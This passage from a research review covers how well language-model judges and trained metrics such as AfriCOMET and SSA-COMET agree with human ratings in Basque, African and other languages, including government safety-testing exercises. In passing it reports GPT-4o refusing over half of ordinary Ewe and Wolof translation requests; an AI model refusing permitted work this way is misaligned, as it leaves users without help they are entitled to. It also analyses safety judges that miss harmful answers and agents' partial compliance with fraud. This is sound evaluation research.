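All the Basque results so far come from RECON. GPT-4o wrote RECON's responses to match target scores, much as GPT-4 had done for the training data. Zubiaga and colleagues also tested their judges on FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers, each scored by three people. They used the most common score as the gold label.

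The table shows correlations with the labels on both tests. "Trained" means fine-tuned on the Prometheus data in all three languages.

| Judge | RECON, English | RECON, Basque | FLASK, English | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.844 | 0.700 | 0.684 | 0.606 |
| Latxa 70B, untrained | 0.803 | 0.750 | 0.594 | 0.424 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.440 | 0.336 |
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.393 | 0.308 |
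| M-Prometheus | 0.829 | 0.689 | 0.339 | 0.227 |

A team choosing a judge would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests. On the Basque version of RECON, both trained versions of Latxa, which are free and have 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.2 by at least 0.10. On FLASK, GPT-5.2's correlation was nearly twice as high as theirs.

Training also raised the 70-billion-parameter model's correlation in Basque from 0.75 to 0.83 on RECON but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.34 on FLASK. A team that tested only on RECON would think that training had worked.

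The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's tables give different scores for the untrained model. On the Basque version of FLASK, its score is 0.424 in one table and 0.372 in another, and the lower figure would make the fall less than half as large. In English, the score starts at either 0.594 or 0.524 and ends at 0.440, so the fall is substantial either way. The appendix covers only the smaller models on RECON, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

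The smaller Latxa improved on FLASK, from 0.213 to 0.308 in Basque, but remained a poor judge. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that small models have too little grading ability to do without the training, while large ones already grade fairly well and lose some of that ability. With each round of training, the large model gave more answers a 5. Its grades for conciseness and readability came slightly closer to people's, but its grades for factual accuracy and logical correctness moved further away. One would expect this if it had mainly learned what GPT-4's good answers look like.

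GPT-4o's labels may not explain the whole contrast, because the two tests also contain different material. RECON has a rubric for each question and responses at five deliberately different levels of quality. FLASK has 12 broad criteria and answers from real chatbots, which are probably harder to tell apart. Every judge in the table did worse on FLASK.

The original Prometheus results help to separate the two explanations. Prometheus did poorly on three sets of chatbot answers. For one of them, from FLASK, the gold labels were grades from GPT-4, Prometheus's own teacher, yet the correlation was only 0.47. Unfamiliar material was therefore enough to make a trained judge do poorly even when its teacher supplied the labels. Human grades for the answers in RECON would show how much the labels add to the problem.

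Neither test shows whether a judge can recognise bad Basque. The people who scored FLASK read English answers, which a model later translated into Basque, and each translation kept the score of its English original. Professional translators corrected the Basque version of RECON, so it should contain few language errors. GPT-5.2's 0.606 in Basque is therefore evidence that it can follow the content of a Basque answer, but not that it would notice unnatural wording.

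### Newer multilingual judges and their teachers

In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) relied less on the teacher for labels. They started from more than 3 million examples that already had labels, including human preferences and exam questions with known answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote the reasoning and verdict for each example. GPT-4.1 wrote any missing rubrics and translated the instructions.

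They kept an example only if the teacher's verdict matched the existing label in three versions: one all in English, one with translated instructions, and one with both instructions and reasoning in the target language. They also dropped examples that a smaller model could solve every time. The final set has 100,000 examples in 72 languages.

This filter keeps the student from learning verdicts that contradict the labels, but it also removes every example where people and the teacher chose different answers. If Yoruba speakers dislike an answer for a reason the teacher doesn't detect, the filter drops that example from the student's training data.

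The gains from this training were modest. The largest mR3 model averaged 85.0% on four preference benchmarks, about 1 point more than both its teacher and its base model, Qwen3 14B. On a test of regional and cultural knowledge in 44 languages, the teacher scored higher, with 71.7% to mR3's 70.6%.

M-Prometheus 14B averaged 71% on the same four benchmarks. Its older base model explains only part of the gap, because the same base model averaged 81% after mR3 training. On one benchmark, which covers Indonesian, M-Prometheus was right 48% of the time, while its base model was right 70% before any training as a judge.

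Anugraha and colleagues also asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate the judges' reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3. When mR3 reasoned in the speakers' language, it averaged 2.78 for factual correctness, compared with 2.06 for Qwen3. But the speakers didn't grade the answers themselves, and an explanation can be sound and fluent even when the grade is wrong. mR3 was more accurate when it reasoned in English, so a team may have to choose between the most accurate verdicts and explanations that local readers can check.

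Training another model on mR3's preferences gives better evidence that mR3 is useful. That model's accuracy on the 44-language knowledge test rose from 65.0% to 68.8%, and the test needs no judge because its questions have known answers. The model's win rate in open-ended chat also rose, from 39% to 45%, but GPT-4.1 Mini decided the winners, and the larger GPT-4.1 had written rubrics for mR3.

DIBJudge, from 2026, uses the same training data as mR3, and therefore the same teachers. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on this data in the ordinary way, it still markedly preferred machine-translated text in low-resource languages. Checking the teachers' verdicts against existing labels had not removed that bias.

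Trained judges also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained English judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult mathematics problems, every judge became less accurate. Retraining on the newer answers consistently helped, so at least part of the loss came from outdated examples, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data. A Yoruba judge trained on answers from today's chatbots would probably need new Yoruba examples as the chatbots improve. If those examples came from a teacher model, Yoruba speakers would need to check each new set.

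## Translation metrics trained on African-language ratings

Yoruba speakers can grade the text themselves instead of checking a teacher model's grades. Researchers have collected such grades for translations in more than a dozen African languages and used them to train and test small metrics. Translation is easier to rate than open-ended chat because the rater mainly has to decide whether the Yoruba means the same as the English.

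### How a COMET-style metric works

COMET predicts human ratings from three vectors, one each for the source $s$, the machine translation $h$ and the human reference $r$. To make each vector, an encoder that has learned from raw text in many languages turns every token into a list of numbers, and COMET merges these lists. In the original version by Rei and colleagues, it then joins several comparisons of the three vectors into one long vector:

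$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and the semicolons mean that the pieces are joined end to end. A small network turns $x$ into a score.

Language coverage matters in both the encoder's training text and the human ratings. If the encoder was trained on plenty of Yoruba text, two Yoruba sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so $|h - r|$ will be small for a good translation. The network then learns from the ratings how much each kind of difference matters to people. A metric trained without Yoruba ratings can still apply what it learned from ratings of German or Chinese translations, but only if the encoder represents Yoruba well.

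### AfriCOMET's African encoder

Wang, Adelani and colleagues built the first COMET model for African languages (*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, 2023). They first simplified the rating guidelines, because the standard professional scheme has many error categories and was hard for non-experts to learn. In their version, the rater highlights each error and labels it as an addition, an omission, a mistranslation or untranslated text. The rater then scores how much of the meaning survives, from 0 (nonsense) to 100 (all of it), with descriptions at 34 and 67 as a guide.

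At least two bilingual native speakers rated each translation, after practising on 20 examples and discussing their disagreements. Wang and colleagues dropped every translation whose scores differed by more than 34 points, which removed 4 of 520 translations into Twi but 280 of 520 into Igbo. They report a correlation of 0.80 between raters, which is high partly because of this rule.

The researchers used the remaining rated translations, about 6,700, only to select and test models. They trained AfriCOMET on existing ratings that included no African languages. Its encoder, AfroXLM-R, is a version of the general encoder XLM-R with extra training on text in 17 African languages.

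The table shows Spearman correlations with human scores for translations from English. The middle two columns differ only in the encoder. AfriCOMET uses the African encoder. It also learns to score a translation from the source alone, from the reference alone and from both, and it averages the three scores.

| Translated into | GPT-4 | General encoder | African encoder | AfriCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
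| Swahili | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Hausa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Igbo | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Somali | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Kikuyu | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Yoruba | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Luo | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Xhosa | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Twi | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The African encoder helped in every language except Swahili. It helped even in Kikuyu and Luo, which weren't among its 17 languages. GPT-4 still did better than AfriCOMET in Yoruba and Swahili. The Xhosa results are little use for judging any of the evaluators, because at least half the translations had a perfect score, which left few differences to detect.

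Wang and colleagues also tried adding an older set of African-language ratings to the training data. It covered 46 language pairs but only 99 source sentences, and only one person had rated each translation. Adding it lowered the Spearman correlation, so training on a small, narrow set of human ratings can make a metric worse.

A later version of AfriCOMET uses an encoder trained on 76 languages. In *Evaluating WMT 2024 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on AfriMTE*, Wang, Adelani and Stenetorp found that adapting a metric to particular languages, transferring knowledge from other languages and using larger models all improved results on translations involving African languages.

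### The SSA-MTE ratings

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected enough ratings of African-language translations to train a metric. Their dataset, SSA-MTE, covers translations from English into nine languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Amharic, and from French into Ewe, Lingala and Wolof. It also has a smaller test set of translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

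For the first 12 languages, the source text was 1,500 sentences from the news site Global Voices. Up to six systems, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, translated them. GPT-4o refused more than half of the requests for Ewe and Wolof. Professional translators wrote the references without machine help.

Candidate raters took a test of 22 translations, two of them repeats. The researchers looked for people who gave the repeats nearly the same score, gave scores consistent with the errors they had highlighted, and mostly scored within 20 points of each other. They hired the best two in each language. Each rater scored 3,300 translations, including 300 that both scored.

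Even after this selection, agreement varied widely. The correlation between the two raters was 0.76 in Twi and 0.57 in Yoruba, but only 0.31 in Igbo and 0.25 in Zulu. Zulu translations were generally good, so they may have varied too little in quality for the raters' scores to correlate strongly. The researchers kept Igbo, Zulu and Lingala out of the test set.

The Igbo and Zulu training data include only ratings from the native speaker whose scores were closer to those of an AfriCOMET model. These ratings may therefore partly reproduce that model's biases.

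The final dataset has about 65,000 ratings, about 50,000 of them for training. SSA-COMET combines these with the non-African ratings and the 76-language encoder.

### Whether prompted models do better

Li, Wang and colleagues compared SSA-COMET with eight prompted models. Each model received the raters' scoring scale and five rated translations in the same language, chosen to cover the range of scores. The table shows Spearman correlations with human scores. Its second column shows how well the two raters agreed on the 300 translations they both rated. ChrF++ is untrained and mainly counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

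| Translated into | Two raters | chrF++ | AfriCOMET | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SSA-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Luo | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Wolof | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Twi | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Ewe | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Amharic | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
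| Kinyarwanda | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Yoruba | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The paper compares eight language models with trained metrics in these languages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tied with SSA-COMET, and the other seven did worse. Five of the eight, including GPT-4o (0.51), also did worse than AfriCOMET, which had no African ratings in its training data.

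Scores from SSA-COMET and Gemini both agreed with the raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with each other. This somewhat overstates SSA-COMET's performance because, in most of these languages, it had been trained on thousands of other ratings by the same two people.

The prompted models also relied on human ratings. Without the five rated examples, Claude's average fell from 0.58 to 0.47 and the larger Llama 4 model's from 0.51 to 0.33. Five ratings take little effort to collect, so a team that prompts a model in a new language should try to include some. Asking the models to list errors before scoring lowered every model's average, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

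These prompted models date from early 2025 or before. The best models have since almost closed the gap between Yoruba and English on exam questions, so a leading model would probably beat SSA-COMET today. Cheaper models might not, since the four open-weight judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested on SSA-MTE ratings in 2026 averaged at most 0.46. SSA-COMET also runs on a single graphics card and scores about 1,200 translations in under two minutes.

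### How much the African ratings helped

On SSA-MTE, COMET-22, which has a general encoder and was not trained on African-language ratings, averaged 0.34. A similar metric with the 76-language encoder averaged 0.48. Training on the three combinations of inputs raised this to 0.54, and adding the African-language ratings raised it to 0.63. By this estimate, the encoder contributed more (0.14) than the ratings (0.09).

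The gain from training on the ratings nearly disappears on the older AfriMTE test, which has different raters and uses Wikipedia text. SSA-COMET's average rank correlation was 0.507 and AfriCOMET's was 0.505. Even in the six languages that have ratings of translations from English in both datasets, the averages are almost identical (0.487 and 0.486). Li, Wang and colleagues present the AfriMTE results as evidence that SSA-COMET remains effective on a different kind of text. Its Pearson correlation was higher than AfriCOMET's (0.59 compared with 0.54), but it ranked the translations no better.

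One explanation is that SSA-COMET partly learned patterns specific to certain raters and translation systems, since its training and test data mostly share the same ones. The AfriMTE test sets are also small, with at most 250 translations each, so a modest improvement in a single language might not show up. SSA-COMET will probably still do less well on the Yoruba team's own texts than the SSA-MTE results suggest.

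SSA-COMET did worse than chrF++ in Emakhuwa, a language missing from both its encoder's training text and its training ratings. The missing text is probably the main cause. AfriCOMET had no training ratings in any of these languages, yet it scored at least 0.48 in the nine its encoder covers and only 0.24 in Emakhuwa.

A lack of ratings alone is less of a problem. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) added a test set in Nyanja, a southern African language with no ratings in SSA-COMET's training data. The averages in the two papers imply correlations in Nyanja of about 0.67 for SSA-COMET and 0.69 for AfriCOMET. Both metrics worked well, but SSA-COMET's training on ratings in other African languages gave it no advantage.

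On this larger test of 11 languages, chrF averaged 0.51, compared with 0.47 for MetricX-25, Google's much larger trained metric, and 0.36 for COMET-22. ChrF may have had an advantage, because SSA-MTE had removed translations with a very high human score and a very low chrF score, or the reverse. This filter was meant to remove careless ratings, but it also removes chrF's worst mistakes.

### The WMT25 evaluation task

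Simple metrics also did surprisingly well in a broader comparison without that filter. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs. The comparison was separate from the WMT25 instruction task but used the same translations and human ratings.

The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The third column is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well an evaluator ranks whole translation systems. The last column shows how often an evaluator put two translations of the same text in the same order as people did, counting ties.

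| Evaluator | Method | Ranking systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted o3, with reference | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted, no reference | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with reference | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| chrF | Compares characters with reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.71 | 0.54 |
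| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Large models ranked systems best, and simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference did best on single translations. GPT-4.1 and Claude did poorly on single translations, but the organisers asked them for only a number and gave them no reference, so their results don't show that prompted models are bad at this task. TASER-Ref, a prompted model that had a reference, almost matched the simple metrics. Its version without a reference scored 0.50.

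COMET-22 may have ranked systems badly because developers had tuned some of them to score well on metrics like it. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

Bhojpuri and Maasai had the least text of the target languages. In Bhojpuri, simple metrics scored highest both at ranking translation systems and at judging single translations. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, scored 0.87 at ranking systems, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for COMET-22. On single translations, chrF scored 0.67, GPT-4.1 0.56 and Claude 0.35.

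Some systems had produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, so Lavie and colleagues checked how well evaluators could identify disastrous translations, which people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the disasters and raises few false alarms. A second human rater reached 78%, Claude 61%, GPT-4.1 39%, chrF 36% and COMET-22 30%. Claude was poor at ranking individual translations but much better than chrF at finding the worst ones, so teams might choose different evaluators for blocking bad translations and for comparing systems.

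Maasai had no reference translations, so chrF and BLEU couldn't be used. For ranking systems, CometKiwi-22 scored 0.42 and MetricX-25 scored 0.44, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A control metric given only the English source, not the translation, scored 0.55. GPT-4.1 scored 0.61, and GEMBA-V2, a more elaborate way of prompting GPT-4.1 Mini, scored 0.68. Trained metrics were evidently useless for ranking these Maasai translations, and prompted models weren't much better than guessing. Lavie and colleagues describe robustness across languages as a major remaining challenge.

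### Cost and scope

Collecting the ratings is fairly cheap. Li, Wang and colleagues paid each rater about $590 for 3,300 ratings and spent $700 on 1,500 reference translations, so fees came to about $1,900 per language. Recruitment, candidate tests and the researchers' time would add to this. Each rating cost about 18 cents, roughly fifty times what Han and Kim paid for each model-generated judgement. But researchers can reuse the ratings to test any later metric or judge, as Mehrabi and colleagues did.

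The Yoruba team could download both SSA-COMET and its ratings for free. A team working in a language like Emakhuwa would first need an encoder trained on that language, and there may not be enough text to train one.

These metrics' main limitation is that they grade only translations. SSA-COMET needs a source sentence, so it can't grade a Yoruba answer to a Yoruba question. It could help the team choose a system to translate test questions, or grade the chatbot's answers if the chatbot wrote them in English and then translated them. Even then, an accurate translation of a false answer would get a high score.

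AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET also measure only how much of the source's meaning a translation keeps. Wang and colleagues collected separate fluency ratings for most of their languages but trained AfriCOMET to predict the meaning scores alone. The number of fluency errors in a translation correlated only weakly with its meaning score (−0.35), so a translation could score well on either metric even if a Yoruba speaker would find it stilted.

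## The safety institutes' tests in ten languages

Judges also grade safety, for example by checking whether a chatbot helps someone commit fraud or reveals private information. A judge that misses unsafe answers makes the chatbot look safer than it is. Government institutes have compared judges' safety grades with people's in two exercises, one on chatbots and one on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email.

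The institutes belong to an international network for testing advanced AI. The network has ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Singapore's institute led the chatbot exercise in early 2025, and Vij, Chua and colleagues reported the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

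### One judge in ten languages

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts came from three existing datasets and covered five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safety rules. The full English set had 699 prompts. The institutes used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 prompts in the other nine languages.

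A third model, which Vij and colleagues don't name, judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was acceptable, meaning that it didn't enable or encourage harm. People at the participating institutes then answered the same two questions. The discrepancy rate is the share of cases in which their answers differed from the model's.

| Language | Discrepancy rate | Where the judge had trouble |
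|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Missed harmful answers and refusals |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Accepted harmful instructions that ended with a note on ethics |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Accepted partial leaks of a user's name |
| Persian | 8.9% | Missed refusals that came late in the answer |
| French | 8.3% | Treated a simple warning as enough |
| Korean | 6.7% | Differed from people on borderline answers |
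| English | 5% or less | Accepted help that followed a warning |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Accepted encouragement if it came without instructions |
| Malay | 5% or less | Overlooked invented facts |
| Swahili | 5% or less | Rejected some safe answers |

The amount of training text doesn't explain this order. Japanese is in the highest-resource class of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, and Swahili is three classes lower. The first summary of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), singled out Telugu and Persian and pointed to a shortage of training data. The full results support that for Telugu, but they put Persian behind both Japanese and Mandarin.

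However, the languages weren't all tested on the same prompts. The Persian and Cantonese teams used no jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreements in every non-English language that had them, so their disagreement rates might otherwise have been higher. The Japanese and Swahili tests both included jailbreaking prompts, so comparing them is more informative, although the Japanese reviewers may simply have been stricter.

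It is also unclear what the disagreement rates measure. The published rate for French is 8.3%, but the judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a response was acceptable in 97% of cases. They disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three datasets. The published rate may therefore consist largely of disagreements about refusals, which matter less for safety than cases where the judge accepts a harmful answer.

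### Harmful answers that the judge accepted

The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, which it put to both models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that people called unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses that the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Responses that people called refusals | 152 | 224 |
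| Refusals that the judge missed | 85 | 74 |

The judge accepted about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. But because most responses were acceptable, it disagreed with people about acceptability on only 10% of Model 1's responses and 5% of Model 2's. A judge can therefore have a low discrepancy rate and still miss most of the unacceptable responses.

The Japanese team saw some promise in the judge as a screening tool because it never rejected an acceptable response. But a safety screen mainly needs to catch harmful responses, and the judge let through 59 of the 111 harmful ones. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and these may have influenced some of their own. If so, the judge probably missed more harmful responses than the table shows.

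Errors like these can reverse a safety claim. The judge rated 2.8% of Model 2's responses unacceptable, while human reviewers rated 7.5% unacceptable. A developer with a 5% limit would have passed the model on the judge's figure and failed it on the reviewers'. The judge ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the difference. It found 3.7 times as many unacceptable responses from Model 1 as from Model 2, while the reviewers found 2.7 times as many.

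The judge's errors also affect comparisons between languages. Human reviewers found that each model's share of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10 to 15% of its share in English. In Japanese and Telugu, the judge disagreed with people at least that often, so its errors could hide a real difference between languages or create a false one. The institutes wrote in their first summary that the automated results had looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them. Zhou and colleagues found that, with a single pass mark, a judge can accept very different shares of the same answers in different languages. A team can correct a measured rate for a judge's errors, but only with human labels in the language being tested.

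### Why the judge and people disagreed

Most often, the response began with a warning but then helped. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test requires and advised talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human reviewer thought its tone and detail endorsed the idea. The same pattern was common in English, where privacy prompts caused the most disagreements, so this weakness isn't specific to low-resource languages.

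Indirect refusals were more of a language problem. Vij and colleagues report that models tended to avoid flat refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Persian, where they can seem impolite. In Persian, the models often explained before declining, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start. But it also missed a direct Swahili refusal that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

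The judge could also miss one unsafe detail in an otherwise safe response. When asked in Persian for defence secrets, a model declined to give any but ended by recommending popular messaging apps for passing on such information, and the judge accepted the response.

The labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" don't suit gibberish. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model produced nonsense in Telugu, followed by a claim in English that Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik. The Telugu reviewer marked many responses as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question, and wondered whether such answers might be more dangerous in practice than they seem. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for these cases during the exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend more labels in future.

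Many responses weren't in the language being tested. More than 75% of one model's responses to Telugu prompts were in English, as were 62% of responses in one of the Japanese tests. When prompted in Cantonese, the models mostly replied in English, Mandarin or a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. The rate for Telugu therefore partly measures how the judge handles English answers to Telugu questions, and is weaker evidence of how the judge would grade a chatbot that reliably writes Telugu.

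### Few reviewers, one run and an unnamed judge

Telugu and Persian each had a single reviewer, so their rates reflect both the judge's mistakes and that reviewer's habits. Korean had four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their verdicts on a second look. Seeing the judge's output occasionally prompted them to reconsider. The 6.7% gap between the judge and the Korean reviewers may be no larger than the gap between two of those reviewers.

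The results for each language come from one run, though repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Translation was a bigger source of error. The Malay version of a request to forge handwriting used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound innocent. In Cantonese, a prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* lost its purpose because the reviewer applied Canadian law, under which the poem has been out of copyright since 2016.

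The main limitation for a team choosing a judge is that Vij and colleagues don't name the one they used, so nobody outside the exercise can tell whether another judge would do better or whether a newer version of the same one has improved. They chose it after small-scale checks, partly for its cost.

### Agents in nine languages

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the later exercise, which tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools.

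In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. Two judges, also unnamed, read the full record of each task, including the agent's reasoning and all its tool use, and decided whether the agent had passed.

A large closed model used as a judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. A smaller open model, whose developer says it supports only English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, gives average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28% and concludes that judges can't yet reliably replace people for this work. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

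This time the gaps were largest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The results for Telugu and Swahili, at least, fit the expected pattern better. But Swahili was among the languages with the least disagreement in the chatbot exercise, so a judge that does well on one kind of safety test in a language may do badly on another.

Agents are probably harder to judge than chatbots, because a judge has to follow many steps instead of reading one answer. The higher rates don't prove this, though, because the models, tasks and judges had all changed. Seah and colleagues had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so the reviewers could still consult the verdicts but had less reason to go along with them. The rates leave out tasks that the reviewers couldn't classify, which probably made the judges look better.

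Some disagreements were about whether the request itself was malicious. When a user told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the task as harmless. The original prompt made the judges decide whether each request was malicious, although the organisers already knew. France's institute tried another prompt designed to avoid this step.

In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass. One judge recognised that an agent had begun the task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

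One-sided errors of this size can greatly change a safety result. On average, people passed the better agent on about 46% of tasks. A judge that disagreed with them on 23% of tasks, always by being more lenient, would give a pass rate of about 69%.

South Korea's institute ran into this problem when it used the same two judges to compare models of different sizes. Larger models usually passed more often, but in one family the larger model did worse than the smaller one on fraud. The institute couldn't tell whether the larger model really behaved less safely or the judge had passed responses that should have failed.

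### Industry advice and a check in African languages

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises testers in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) to validate a judge separately in each language and cultural context before relying on it. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, and type of harm, along with how often the raters disagreed, instead of a single combined score.

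For these subjects, the Forum wants graders with native fluency and technical expertise. They also need local knowledge, because an answer that poses little risk in one country could give real help to an attacker in a country with weaker controls on biological materials. The Forum cites the Japanese and Telugu results from the chatbot exercise, and the Japanese result is a good reason to check judges in high-resource languages too. But the brief sets no minimum for agreement or for the number of human labels, so a team could follow it and still run a check too small to be useful.

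*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more substantial check and names the automatic judges it used. The benchmark is a set of harmful requests in seven African languages. For six of the languages, the researchers collected five models' responses to the same 50 prompts, 1,500 responses in all. Three native speakers labelled each response, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

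The judges and the people labelled each response as complying, refusing or deflecting. A deflection neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model hasn't understood the request, so gibberish counts as a deflection. The table shows how often each judge chose the same label as the people did. Its last column gives the most common human label and its share of the responses.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Most common human label |
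|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | Refused, 61.6% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | Complied, 47.6% |
| Nyanja | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | Complied, 41.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | Deflected, 38.8% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | Deflected, 51.2% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | Deflected, 63.2% |
| Average | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | |

In Amharic, a program that labelled every response "deflected" would have done about as well as the best judge. In Yoruba, the judges did much better than such a program, but even the best one mislabelled almost a third of the responses.

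Akinode and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable in lower-resource languages and less commonly supported scripts. GPT-4.1's results fit this well, with 80% agreement in Swahili and about 60% in Yoruba and Igbo. The two newer judges varied less between languages and did about as well in Hausa as in Swahili. All three judges had their lowest agreement in Amharic, the only one of the six languages not written in the Latin alphabet. With only about 250 responses per language, differences of a few points mean little.

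The newer judges were only slightly better than GPT-4.1 on average, even though leading models now answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. A high score on a Yoruba exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade safety in Yoruba.

The judges' accuracy also depended on which model they were grading. They agreed with people on 71% to 73% of responses from GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, but on only 60% to 64% of those from Grok 3. People had labelled just over half of GPT-5.2's and Grok 4's responses as refusals, compared with 23% of Grok 3's. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognise, so a judge may be least reliable on the models that refuse least often, which are the ones that most need checking.

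The extra label also prevents a misleading comparison between languages. The models complied with 22% of the harmful requests in Igbo and Amharic and 29% in Swahili, but the lower rate doesn't show that they are safer in Igbo and Amharic. They deflected more than half of the requests in those two languages, compared with 9% in Swahili, often only because they hadn't understood the request. A model with better Igbo might comply more often.

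Akinode and colleagues paid 20 cents for each evaluation of a response. At that rate, three labels for each of 250 responses would cost the Yoruba team about $150.

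## How to check an evaluator in a new language

Researchers who use language models as judges outside English usually check the judges' accuracy, but often not in the languages where the judge is most likely to fail. Doğruöz and colleagues found 650 papers on language models as judges. Of these, 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 of those used a judge to evaluate text. In 23 of the 33, the researchers compared the judge with people or gold labels in at least one language.

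That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the survey's tables show that only 10 of the 19 papers covering a low-resource language report checking the judge in every language. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human judges only in English. Another used GPT-4o's preferences as gold labels in 18 languages, including Yoruba, without asking any speakers of those languages. In 15 of the 33 papers, all the judges came from a single model family.

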